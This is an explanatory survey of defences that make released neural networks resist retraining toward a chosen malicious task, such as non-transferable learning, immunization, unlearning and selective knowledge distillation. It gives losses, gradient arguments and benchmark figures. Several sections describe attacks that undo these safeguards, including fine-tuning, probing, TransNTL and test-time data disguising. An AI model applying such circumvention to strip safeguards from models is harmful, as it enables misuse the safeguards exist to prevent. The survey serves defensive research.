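# Training neural networks that resist learning a specified malicious task

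## What the problem is and who can retrain the model

Anyone who downloads a neural network can train it further, including to do things its maker never wanted it to do. Since 2021, researchers have looked for ways to prepare a network before release so that this later training fails for one task, specified in advance, while the network stays good at everything else. The unwanted task is called the malicious task, and examples of it are malicious data. The tasks the network should still do well are benign tasks, and examples of them are benign data. The defender prepares the network before release, and the attacker then retrains it to do the malicious task.

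The simplest case is an image classifier. ResNet-18, a small and widely used vision network, is trained on ImageNet photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and its maker publishes it. Someone downloads it and replaces the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into one of the 1,000 category names. They train only the new layer, using photographs of cars labelled by make and model. The network can then sort cars into 196 models far more accurately than chance. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used this set-up, with the public Stanford Cars photographs as a harmless stand-in for a task that a maker might want to exclude. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) mentions harmful uses, such as a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents or someone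 adapting a drug-discovery model to make neurotoxins.

### Training and retraining

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products to get its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the pre-activation to get its activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

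Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. One training step moves all the weights a short distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. A weight whose gradient is zero does not change, no matter how bad the model's answers are, and several defences depend on this.

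Fine-tuning is the same procedure, starting from weights that someone has already trained. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

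The car example uses a linear probe, which is cheaper still. Everything except the new final layer stays frozen, and the attacker solves

minimise over w: Σ ℓ(w(f_θ(x)), y), with θ fixed

where f_θ(x) is the frozen network's description of picture x, w is the new layer, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss on one example. The last layer of ResNet-18 takes 512 numbers as input, so a probe for 196 kinds of car has about 100,000 weights, less than one per cent of the network. A probe can only recombine features that the network already computes, whereas full fine-tuning can build new ones. A defence that stops a probe may therefore do nothing against full fine-tuning.

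### The three requirements

Write M₀ for the original model and M₁ for the model that the defender releases. Let A(M, D) be the model that comes out when someone applies training procedure A to model M with data D. In the form that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, give them, and with slightly simpler symbols, the requirements are:

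1. **Benign performance.** The released model does its original job about as well as before: score_benign(M₁) ≈ score_benign(M₀).
2. **Resistance.** The malicious task stays out of reach after retraining: score_malicious(A(M₁, D_mal)) is low for every feasible procedure A and every malicious dataset D_mal the attacker might use.
3. **Benign retraining.** Other people can still adapt the model to new harmless tasks: score_new(A(M₁, D_new)) ≈ score_new(A(M₀, D_new)).

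Each of these requirements is easy to meet if the others do not matter. The original model keeps all of its benign performance and retrainability but offers no resistance. A network whose weights are all zero resists ordinary gradient training, because the gradients of its weights are also zero, but it is useless. A network with random weights gives an attacker no head start, but it gives no head start on benign tasks either, so its resistance is not specific to the malicious task. A defender who gave up only benign retraining could release a model that performs its original tasks but cannot learn new ones, which would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights.

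*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) treats the ability to retrain the model for harmless tasks as optional, because a model without that ability is still protected. The paper nonetheless recommends keeping it, since people with harmless aims would otherwise have a strong motive to find ways to undo the defence. It also distinguishes strong from weak resistance. Under strong resistance, the model's score on the malicious task never passes a threshold set by the defender, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, passing the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Weak resistance is the more realistic claim. For instance, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) says that its method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

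The problem definition must also specify what counts as a successful attack. An attacker who trains hard enough may end up with a model that recites the malicious examples but has lost most of its other abilities. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the malicious score rises above one threshold while general usefulness stays above another. This is reasonable when the malicious task needs broad competence, as planning a cyberattack does, but harder to defend for the car classifier, because its attacker may not care whether the network can still recognise dogs.

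### What each side knows and controls

Before release, the defender has the original weights, benign data, and a finite sample of malicious data, called the proxy data. The defender can also simulate attacks, and many defences consist of training the model against these simulations. After release, the defender has no control over the model and cannot recall copies of it.

The attacker has the complete released weights and chooses the data, the learning rate, the number of steps, and whether to use full fine-tuning, LoRA or a probe. The attacker may also alter the weights before training begins. The defender knows none of these choices in advance. Even when both have the same task in mind, their examples will differ. For example, two people who separately collect images of Van Gogh paintings will end up with different sets. Resistance therefore has to generalise from the defender's proxy data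 to data the defender has never seen. A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service faces an easier problem, because it can inspect the data that customers send.

The word "feasible" in the resistance requirement limits the attacker's resources, usually to less than it would take to train a comparable model from scratch. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need the released model, so no change to its weights could stop them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves such attackers to policies that govern access to computing power. For large language models, training from scratch takes far more computing power than fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their heaviest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800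 as many, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

Training from scratch also limits what any defence can achieve, since an attacker can always replace the released weights with random ones. Henderson and colleagues therefore aim to make an adversary prefer training from scratch to using the released model. They distinguish two ways to do this, depending on how much malicious data is available. If data are scarce, the released model should learn no more from a small sample than a random network would. If data are plentiful, even a random network may eventually learn the task, so the defender can only aim to ensure that starting from the released model saves no computation.

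Protecting a model against an easy task achieves nothing, because an attacker can train a new network from scratch with very little data. Henderson and colleagues used guessing a person's gender from a short biography as their malicious task, and found that a randomly initialised network passed 90 per cent accuracy after ten examples. A pretrained model had no real advantage until they replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their". Protection is similarly limited when someone else has already published an equally capable model without it, because the attacker can use that one.

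### Refusing, removing and preventing

Research on preventing misuse has three goals that are easy to confuse. The most familiar is refusal, in which the developer trains a chatbot to decline certain requests. The ability to answer remains in the weights, and users can elicit it with unusual wording or fine-tuning.

Removal, usually called unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a capability it already has. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that this is safer than refusal, because a user who gets past an unlearned model's refusals still can't get dangerous knowledge from it. But O'Brien and colleagues, citing earlier tests on language models, report that attackers could consistently undo existing protections by fine-tuning the model for several hundred steps or fewer.

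Prevention concerns a capability the model never had. The ImageNet classifier in the opening example cannot name 196 models of car, so there is nothing to remove. But a new layer can quickly learn to name them from the shape and texture features the classifier already computes, and the defender has to make that learning harder. Resistance to retraining matters for all three goals, but evidence about one does not carry over to another. A refusal rate does not measure whether the knowledge is gone, and successfully removing knowledge does not show that the model would be slow to relearn it.

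### Why a low score at release is weak evidence

The score at release depends on the network's current outputs, but the speed of relearning depends on the gradients that malicious data will produce later, and two networks with identical outputs can have very different gradients. The gradient-sealing paper gives the example of a network with one input, fixed at 1, and two weights. The first weight, u, is positive and produces an activation of u. The second, w, multiplies that activation, so the output is wu. The attacker wants an output of 1 and uses the loss ½(wu − 1)².

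If the defender sets w to zero, the output is zero whatever u is, and the malicious task looks absent. The gradient for w is then −u and the gradient for u is zero, so one training step changes w from 0 to ηu and the output becomes ηu². With a learning rate of 0.1, the output after one step is 0.1 if u = 1 but only 0.001 if u = 0.1, although both models output zero at release. If u were negative, ReLU would make the activation zero, both gradients would be zero, and training on this example would not change the weights. A defense that only slows learning is fragile, because a learning rate one hundred times larger cancels the advantage of the smaller u. In a real network, a step that large would often damage the model's other abilities, which is one reason to measure benign performance during an attack as well as at release.

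Li and colleagues found the same gap in a language model with 2 billion weights. The model had never seen certain facts about a set of invented authors. They applied four unlearning methods to it as a precaution, then attacked each resulting version by fine-tuning it on those facts. They measured the share of each answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicted correctly token by token. The attack raised the score from 0.112 at release to 0.326 for one method, NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 for another, RMU. RMU started lower, but its score rose slightly more (0.225 against 0.214), so a lower score at release did not mean slower learning. The researchers tested the models on the same facts they had used in the attack, so the result shows how readily the models absorb new material, but not whether they can apply it.

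### WMDP and the filtered-data baseline

Nobody can responsibly publish a test of how to build a weapon, so language-model researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li and colleagues, counts 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous material, and removed anything sensitive. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

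A model can score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions. They had trained their own unfiltered model only until it reached 50 per cent, so on the full test it would have scored only slightly higher than a model that always chose the longest answer. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, which left out those that other models could answer from the choices alone, and a second version that scores each answer without showing the alternatives.

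A score after retraining is usually compared with that of a filtered-data baseline, a model trained from scratch on the same data with the malicious part left out. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) calls this baseline the "gold standard". If a defended model relearns the malicious task faster than the baseline, traces of the capability probably survived. If it relearns at the same speed, it behaves like a model that never had the capability, which is the goal of removal. The goal of immunization is a model that learns the task more slowly than the baseline. The baseline itself is far from immune, because a language model that has never read about dangerous viruses still knows English and ordinary biology and will learn the rest much sooner than a randomly initialized network. The baseline is also expensive, since it requires a second full training run, and its quality depends on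 how accurately the malicious data was filtered out.

### Names for the problem since 2021

This problem has several names, partly because computer-vision and language-model researchers came to it separately. Wang and colleagues introduced non-transferable learning in 2021. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) describes it as training a model to work on one domain of data and fail on another. Henderson and colleagues introduced "task blocking" in 2022 and shifted the test to how the model performs after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Zheng and Yeh proposed "immunization" for image generators in 2024, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* set out conditions for it in language models the same year. Language-model researchers also use "tamper resistance" for any safeguard meant to survive changes to the weights, including refusal training. The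 newest name, "preemptive unlearning", comes from the 2026 gradient-sealing paper and emphasizes capabilities that the model has not yet acquired.

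## Training a model to fail on inputs from a chosen domain

Non-transferable learning, the earliest of these methods, trains a network to answer correctly on one kind of input and wrongly on another. Wang, Xu and colleagues proposed it in *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) as a way for companies to protect commercial models from unlicensed use. A company might sell a network that reads handwritten digits and want it to fail on photographs of house numbers. Both tasks have the same ten possible answers, and only the appearance of the inputs differs. A set of inputs with a shared appearance or origin is called a domain. Here the permitted domain supplies the benign data and the excluded domain supplies the malicious data.

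An ordinary network often works on domains it was not trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained one on MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits on varied backgrounds, it also correctly classified 97.0 per cent of the plain digits in MNIST. Most research on this effect tries to strengthen it by making a network's features, the numbers it computes to describe an input, independent of the domain. Non-transferable learning does the opposite and makes the features depend on the domain.

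### The loss function

The method treats the network as two parts: a feature extractor Φ and a classifier that turns the features into an answer. Each training step uses one batch of examples from each domain and reduces this loss:

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

L_dis = min(β′, α′ · MMD(Φ(x_S), Φ(x_A)))

L_S is the error on the permitted domain, L_A is the error on the excluded domain, and L_dis measures how far apart the two domains' features are. Because of the minus sign, reducing L lowers L_S and raises L_A and L_dis. The scaling factors α and α′ are 0.1, and the caps β and β′ are 1.0.

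Both error terms use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical. A label puts all of its probability on the correct class, so the divergence between label and prediction is −log of the probability the network gives that class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90 per cent and 4.6 if it is 1 per cent. Because the divergence can grow without limit, the excluded domain could dominate training without the caps. Once the product reaches β, the second term is constant and its gradient is zero, so only the permitted domain still affects the weights.

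MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points. If z and z′ are features of two permitted inputs, and v and v′ are features of two excluded inputs, then

MMD = E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(z, v)] + E[k(v, v′)], with k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²)

where E means the average over many pairs. The function k is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two domains have the same distribution of features, the three averages cancel and the MMD is zero. If each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other, the first and last averages are close to 1 and the middle one is close to 0, so the MMD approaches 2.

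Wang and colleagues first considered a simpler loss without the distance term, but rejected it because training might change only the classifier and leave the two domains' features similar. Someone with a few labelled examples from the excluded domain could then restore its accuracy by adapting the classifier. Multiplying the two terms avoids this problem because L_dis is zero while the features coincide, so wrong answers on the excluded domain do not reduce the loss. According to *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025), excluded inputs then end up in a separate cluster far from the permitted ones.

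### Accuracy at release

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five digit datasets, starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet. They used 8,000 training images per domain and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent when MNIST is the permitted domain. Random guessing would score about 10 per cent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Excluded domain known | Excluded domain unknown |
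|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (permitted) | 98.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| USPS (scanned envelopes) | 86.4 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 33.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| MNIST-M (varied backgrounds) | 57.4 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| SYN-D (synthetic digits) | 35.7 | 8.9 | 11.0 |

The USPS result is the most informative, because the ordinary network already performed poorly on house numbers and synthetic digits. Accuracy on the excluded domain fell most in the experiment when MNIST-M was the permitted domain and MNIST was the excluded one. It fell from 97.0 to 11.7 per cent on MNIST, but only from 91.3 to 89.2 per cent on MNIST-M.

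CIFAR10 and STL10 are datasets of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With STL10 permitted and CIFAR10 excluded, the network scored 9.4 per cent on CIFAR10 and 85.4 per cent on STL10, compared with 87.0 per cent on STL10 after ordinary training. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on STL10 from 88.0 to 83.0 per cent but did little to improve the protection, as accuracy on CIFAR10 stayed between 8.7 and 12.2 per cent. Hong and colleagues later repeated the comparison on these two datasets in NTLBench, the benchmark that accompanies their 2025 survey. Ordinary training gave 88.2 per cent on the permitted domain and 65.7 per cent on the excluded one, while non-transferable learning gave 83.9 and 9.9 per cent.

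Non-transferable learning reduces accuracy on the permitted domain much more when the data is difficult. On DomainNet, which has 345 categories, it reduced this accuracy from 45.6 to 7.6 per cent in the same benchmark. The resulting model fails the first requirement, benign performance, even without an attack.

Later variants mostly change how training separates the domains. A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), objected in *Model Barrier* that the MMD term ignores outliers and the class of each image, which can harm recognition on the permitted domain. Their method, CUTI-domain, creates intermediate examples by giving excluded images the style of permitted ones. It uses the mean and variance of the features, which reflect properties such as texture and brightness more than the object shown. The network then trains to fail on both the intermediate and the excluded images. On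 four collections of digit images, accuracy on the permitted domain fell by an average of 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.30 for the original method. Accuracy on the excluded domains fell by 55.9 points instead of 46.5, although the ordinary networks in this experiment were mostly more accurate on those domains and so had further to fall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Say No to Freeloader* under the name CUPI-domain.

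### When the defender has no excluded data

The last column of the table above comes from a version that generates its own excluded domain. It uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise and a class label into a picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones and to predict their class. The procedure then freezes the discriminator and continues to train the generator with a new loss:

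L_aug = −min(d, MMD(real features, generated features)) + CE(predicted class, intended class)

CE is cross-entropy, the same −log penalty as before. The first term moves the generated pictures away from the permitted domain until they reach distance d, and the second keeps them recognisable as the intended digit. Wang and colleagues used five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5. At each distance they froze different portions of the generator to produce four sets of pictures, each departing from the originals in a different way. They then used all of these pictures in place of the excluded domain in the main loss.

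The protection is less consistent than with real examples. When SYN-D was the permitted domain, for example, accuracy on MNIST fell only from 60.4 to 39.2 per cent. This version is also poorly suited to blocking a malicious task, because the defender never specifies one. The network learns to fail on anything that looks different from the permitted domain, including harmless inputs.

### Text models and secret keys

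Labels for the excluded domain are often harder to obtain than the inputs themselves. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, removed the need for them. They used BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, on a task with three possible answers and text from five genres, including fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations. Their loss is

L = L_CE + β · L_DC − λ · min(c, MMD)

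L_CE is the ordinary error on the permitted genre. L_DC is the error of an extra classifier that predicts a text's genre from the features. Reducing that error makes the two genres easier to distinguish, and the MMD term pushes them apart as before, up to the cap c. The weights β and λ set the strength of each term.

Accuracy on the excluded genres fell to between 32.6 and 40.0 per cent, where random guessing would give 33.3. For example, accuracy on government text fell from 80.4 to 34.6 per cent when it was excluded and travel writing was permitted. Average accuracy on the permitted genres fell by only about one point.

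This loss does not directly penalise correct answers on the excluded genre. Zeng and Lu justify the loss with a theorem that puts an upper limit on a model's error in a new domain, and the limit rises as the domains move apart. But a higher limit allows more error without guaranteeing it. In practice, their models tended to give every excluded text the same label. If most texts in an excluded domain had that label, the model would appear to work well.

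The same paper added a secret key that restores access. One version is a fixed sentence that the user puts before the text. During training, the MMD term pulls excluded texts with the key towards the permitted genre and pushes those without it away. This key raised average accuracy on excluded genres from 36.0 to 69.7 per cent. The other version is an adapter, a small module of 99,000 weights that transforms the input before BERT processes it. It raised accuracy from 36.1 to 74.4 per cent, close to the average of about 75 for unprotected models. This result shows that a network can fail almost completely on a domain while retaining nearly everything it needs to succeed there. It does not show that an outsider could build an adapter afterwards, because this one was trained together with the network.

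### What happens after retraining

The losses above raise the error of the released model, M₁, on the excluded domain, but they don't include the retrained model, A(M₁, D_mal), which is the subject of the second requirement. Large errors may even help the attacker at first. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang et al., 2024) shows that with cross-entropy, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so it is largest when the network is confidently wrong.

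Wang and colleagues tested six watermark-removal methods on networks whose excluded domain was images with a faint pattern. Several of these methods retrained the network on 30 per cent of its training data for 200 epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy on the patterned images stayed below 17 per cent. However, none of the methods used correctly labelled images from the excluded domain, which would be the most direct attack.

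Deng and colleagues carried out that attack on a network trained to classify ten kinds of ImageNet photograph. The excluded task was CIFAR-10, which has different categories. This is closer to the car example than the digit experiments are, because the attacker wants a new set of answers. After non-transferable learning, the network scored 10.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. Twenty epochs of full fine-tuning raised that to between 84.4 and 86.7 per cent, depending on whether the attacker first replaced the last layer. The undefended network reached about 85 per cent, and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7. When the attacker kept the last layer, the defence slowed learning at first. The defended network scored 11.7 per cent after one epoch, compared with 42.8 for the undefended one, but the gap was one point by the tenth epoch.

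A linear probe reached 56.2 per cent accuracy on the excluded task with the defended network, compared with 44.5 per cent with the undefended one. One possible reason is that the defence had trained on CIFAR-10 images and so taught the network features that describe them. Non-transferable learning also lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6 to 90.2 per cent.

Hong and colleagues tested five methods on CIFAR10 and STL10 against attackers with three kinds of data. Each attacker had 10 per cent as many images as the training set and up to 50 epochs. The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of attack reached on the excluded domain. Without a defence or any retraining, accuracy on that domain was 65.7 per cent.

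| Method | At release | Permitted images only | Labelled excluded images | Unlabelled excluded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable learning | 9.9 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 43.6 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 56.7 |

H-NTL separates an image's content from its style and trains the network to rely on style in the excluded domain. SOPHON adds simulated fine-tuning to the defender's training. *Patronus* (2025) classes SOPHON's goal separately, as "non-fine-tunable learning".

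The attacker who had only permitted images succeeded by exploiting a side effect of the defence. Networks trained to fail on one domain also become less accurate on slightly altered images from the permitted domain. The attack, TransNTL, retrains the network to treat altered and unaltered images alike, which also restores much of its accuracy on the excluded domain. Ordinary retraining on permitted images had little effect on the first four methods. Hong and colleagues also proposed a countermeasure, which trains the network before release to behave consistently on altered images.

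CUTI-domain's 15.9 per cent against labelled images probably doesn't show resistance, because an attacker who has labels can ignore them and use the method for unlabelled images, which reached 63.8 per cent. The low figure therefore reflects the four simple retraining procedures in that part of the benchmark. Those procedures also damaged the network. The run that reached 15.9 per cent left only 13.3 per cent accuracy on the permitted domain. The smaller data budget and the different network may explain why the original method looked stronger here than in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

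### Suitable and unsuitable uses

This level of protection suits an owner who keeps the weights private and wants to control what customers do with a hosted model. Zeng and Lu describe a service that uses one network instead of two to give ordinary users access to some domains and paying members access to all of them. Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to images, with a network that scored 98.5 per cent on MNIST digits with a faint authorised pattern and 11.6 per cent on digits without it. An owner can also train a network to fail on images with a pattern that only they know, then use that failure to show that a suspected copy is theirs.

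Even a hosted model is not fully secure. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, raised accuracy on excluded domains by up to 55.7 percentage points with access only to the model's outputs.

The method is poorly suited to published weights that someone has a reason to retrain. Hong and colleagues suggest that all existing forms of non-transferable learning could protect language models from harmful fine-tuning by treating harmful data as the excluded domain, but their own benchmark results give little reason to expect that protection to last. The method is also a poor fit when the benign and malicious tasks use the same inputs, such as two different judgments about the same photographs of faces, because it needs the tasks to have separate domains.

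Excluded inputs that are moved to a distant cluster still produce activations and gradients that retraining can use. Zero-activation filtering instead tries to prevent malicious inputs from producing any activation.

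## Distilling features so that malicious inputs produce no activation

Students in a deep-learning course at MIT proposed an early version of this idea, selective knowledge distillation, for image classifiers in 2023. Their method trains a network so that the input to its last layer is all zeros for every malicious image. An attacker who adds a new last layer then cannot use it to tell malicious images apart. The project is a proof of concept on small networks and small images, but the mechanism is simple enough to check by hand.

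The method changes the network's features because changing only its answers gives no protection against someone training a new last layer. Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, retrained only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier on a small sample that left out one of the ten classes. Accuracy on that class fell from 92.9 per cent to zero, but the paper's supplement, *Revisiting Machine Unlearning* (2025), reports that a new linear probe on the same network still recognised 92.9 per cent of the images. More elaborate unlearning methods have a similar weakness because, according to *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026), they mainly turn the last layer's weights away from the removed classes and leave intact the features that layer uses.

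Leaving the malicious images out of training doesn't stop a probe from recognising them either. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 without some of its 100 classes, then trained linear probes on classes that included the missing ones. The probes recognised 75.5 per cent of images from the missing classes, compared with 4.6 per cent when the network had random weights. Across datasets, probes recognised more of these images where the original model was more accurate. A defender who wants to stop a probe therefore has to alter the features deliberately.

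### The training procedure

Selective knowledge distillation uses two networks with almost the same architecture, a teacher and a student.

1. Train the teacher on benign images until it classifies them well. It does not need any resistance to retraining.
2. Run each benign image through the teacher and record the values in its second-to-last layer. This list of numbers becomes the image's target.
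3. Give every malicious image the same target, a list with −100 for every unit.
4. Build the student without the teacher's last layer and without the ReLU that precedes it. Train the student to reproduce the targets for both sets of images.
5. Add the ReLU and a new last layer. Train only this last layer, using benign images and their ordinary labels.

In ordinary distillation, the student copies the teacher on all inputs, often to get a smaller network with similar performance. Here it copies the teacher only on benign images, which is why the method is called selective. The student has to train without the ReLU in step 4 because a ReLU cannot output −100. Once the ReLU is in place, malicious images should produce only zeros, while benign images still produce roughly the teacher's activations. The design also sets this layer's biases to zero. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its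 pre-activation, and without one, a negative value has to come from the image's features.

A target of −100 works much better than zero would. The student never reproduces its targets exactly, and errors around zero would leave many units slightly positive. With a target of −100, the student can miss by 90 and the unit will still be inactive. Giving all malicious images the same target also matters, because it trains the student to discard the differences between them.

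The large target has a price on the benign side. Suppose the student minimises squared error, and an image is so ambiguous that it has probability q of being malicious. If a benign image like it would have a target of 2 for some unit, the value with the lowest expected error is

−100q + 2(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is below 2/102, or about 2 per cent. A student that fits its training data in this way would block any image with even a small chance of being malicious, including some unusual cats that look like dogs. It would let through mainly malicious images that it confidently misclassifies as benign.

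### Why zero activations stop learning

Let a stand for the activations that enter the second-to-last layer, W for that layer's weights, U for the weights of the attacker's new last layer and b for its biases. The network then computes

z = Wa, h = ReLU(z), s = Uh + b, p = softmax(s)

where z holds the pre-activations, h the activations and s one score per class. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The loss J is cross-entropy. If y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradients are

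∂J/∂b = p − y

∂J/∂U = (p − y)hᵀ

∂J/∂z = Uᵀ(p − y) ∘ [z > 0]

∂J/∂W = (∂J/∂z)aᵀ

The symbol ∘ means unit-by-unit multiplication, and [z > 0] is 1 for units with a positive pre-activation and 0 for the rest. Clark's *Computing Neural Network Gradients* derives the same expressions for a network with one hidden layer.

If every pre-activation is negative, the attacker's gradients are zero for every parameter except b. The gradient of U is zero because it contains h as a factor. The gradient of W is zero because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a small change in z would not change the output. Gradients for all earlier layers pass through z, so they are zero too.

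In this example, a layer has three units and a new task has five classes. The new layer's weights and biases all start at zero, except the weights for the first class, which start at (0.5, 2, 1). The table shows what happens to two images from the third class, one that passes the filter and one that the filter blocks.

| | Image that gets through | Blocked image |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations z | (2, 0.5, −1) | (−100, −98, −103) |
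| Activations h | (2, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Scores s | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Error p − y, which is also the gradient of b | (0.65, 0.09, −0.91, 0.09, 0.09) | (0.2, 0.2, −0.8, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Gradient of the third class's weights | (−1.82, −0.46, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Gradient of z | (0.32, 1.30, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network misclassifies both images. On the first, a training step raises the third class's weights for the two active units and can also adjust the earlier layers. On the second, the step can change only the class biases. With a learning rate of 0.1, the third class's bias rises from 0 to 0.08 and the other four fall to −0.02.

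Biases cannot distinguish between images, because they add the same amounts to every image's class scores. If the five classes are equally common, the errors cancel when averaged over the dataset, and the network can do no better than give each class a probability of 20 per cent. Its loss stays at log 5, about 1.61, and its accuracy at 20 per cent, since every image gets the same prediction. With unequal classes, the biases would learn the class frequencies. If 40 per cent of the images were trucks, for example, the network could reach 40 per cent accuracy by always predicting "truck", without learning anything about the images.

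The argument holds only if the activations are exactly zero. Very small activations would give little protection, because the new layer can compensate with large weights. Adam, a common training algorithm, makes those weights easier to reach because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Its steps are therefore about the same length whether the gradients are around 1 or around 0.001, but gradients that have always been zero produce no step.

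Units that are always inactive also occur by accident in ordinary training. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a dead neuron as one that becomes inactive on the entire training set and remains so. It explains that such a neuron has difficulty recovering because its incoming weights receive zero or very small gradients. Selective knowledge distillation tries to make every unit in a layer dead on the attacker's data while the layer still works normally on benign data.

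### How leakage weakens the filter

A real student network will not give negative values on every malicious image. Let m be the share of malicious images that leave at least one unit active. Suppose the attacker's new layer classifies all of these correctly, and the blocked images are still spread evenly over the five classes. The network gives every blocked image the same answer, which is right for one in five, so

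accuracy ≤ m + (1 − m)/5

Leakage of 5 per cent allows 24 per cent accuracy, leakage of 25 per cent allows 40 per cent, and leakage of 50 per cent allows 60 per cent. These figures are for a new layer that classifies every leaked image correctly, which favours the attacker because an image that activates a single unit provides less information than one that activates hundreds. If the layer classified only 70 per cent of the leaked images correctly, leakage of 25 per cent would give 32.5 per cent accuracy.

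However, the assumption about the blocked images can make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose the filter lets through every truck and blocks everything else. Leakage is then 20 per cent, and the formula gives an accuracy limit of 36 per cent. But the new layer can reach 40 per cent by labelling all the trucks correctly and giving the other images one answer, which is right for a quarter of them. A limit of m + 20 per cent holds however the leaks are distributed, because the blocked images of any one class make up at most a fifth of the dataset.

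Low leakage is hard to achieve because a single active unit is enough to let an image through. ResNet-18 has 512 units before its last layer. If each were positive on one malicious image in a thousand, independently of the others, about 40 per cent of malicious images would activate at least one. The actual figure could be much lower because units in a real network are not independent. Still, an average over units can make a filter look better than it is, so it is more useful to measure the share of malicious images on which all the units are zero.

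### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The students tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images in each of ten classes. The first five classes were benign and the last five malicious. In the order given in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the benign classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the malicious ones are dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. This split is demanding for a filter because the network has to produce useful activations for cats but none for dogs, and for automobiles but none for trucks.

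They used 40,000 images to prepare the networks, 10,000 for retraining and 10,000 for testing. After measuring accuracy on benign test images, they replaced the last layer, froze all the others and trained the new layer on malicious images using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. They measured accuracy on malicious test images during this training. All results are averages over five random seeds.

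The experiment compared two new defences, reversed meta-learning (which trains a network against simulated retraining) and selective knowledge distillation, with a popular unlearning method as the baseline. Networks prepared with any of the three still learned the malicious classes to some extent. With selective knowledge distillation, accuracy on those classes did not go much above 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Both new methods were more accurate than the baseline on benign images, which surprised the students because unlearning methods are supposed to preserve performance on the data they keep.

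The filter therefore slowed the attacker down but did not block the task. If accuracy reached 40 per cent, at least 20 per cent of the malicious test images must have got through, whatever their distribution over the classes. The students also counted these misses directly and described them as generally low. Both findings can hold if "low" includes around 20 per cent, or if the filter let through a larger share of the test images than of the images used for the count. The second would be unsurprising, because a network usually fits the images it trained on better than new ones.

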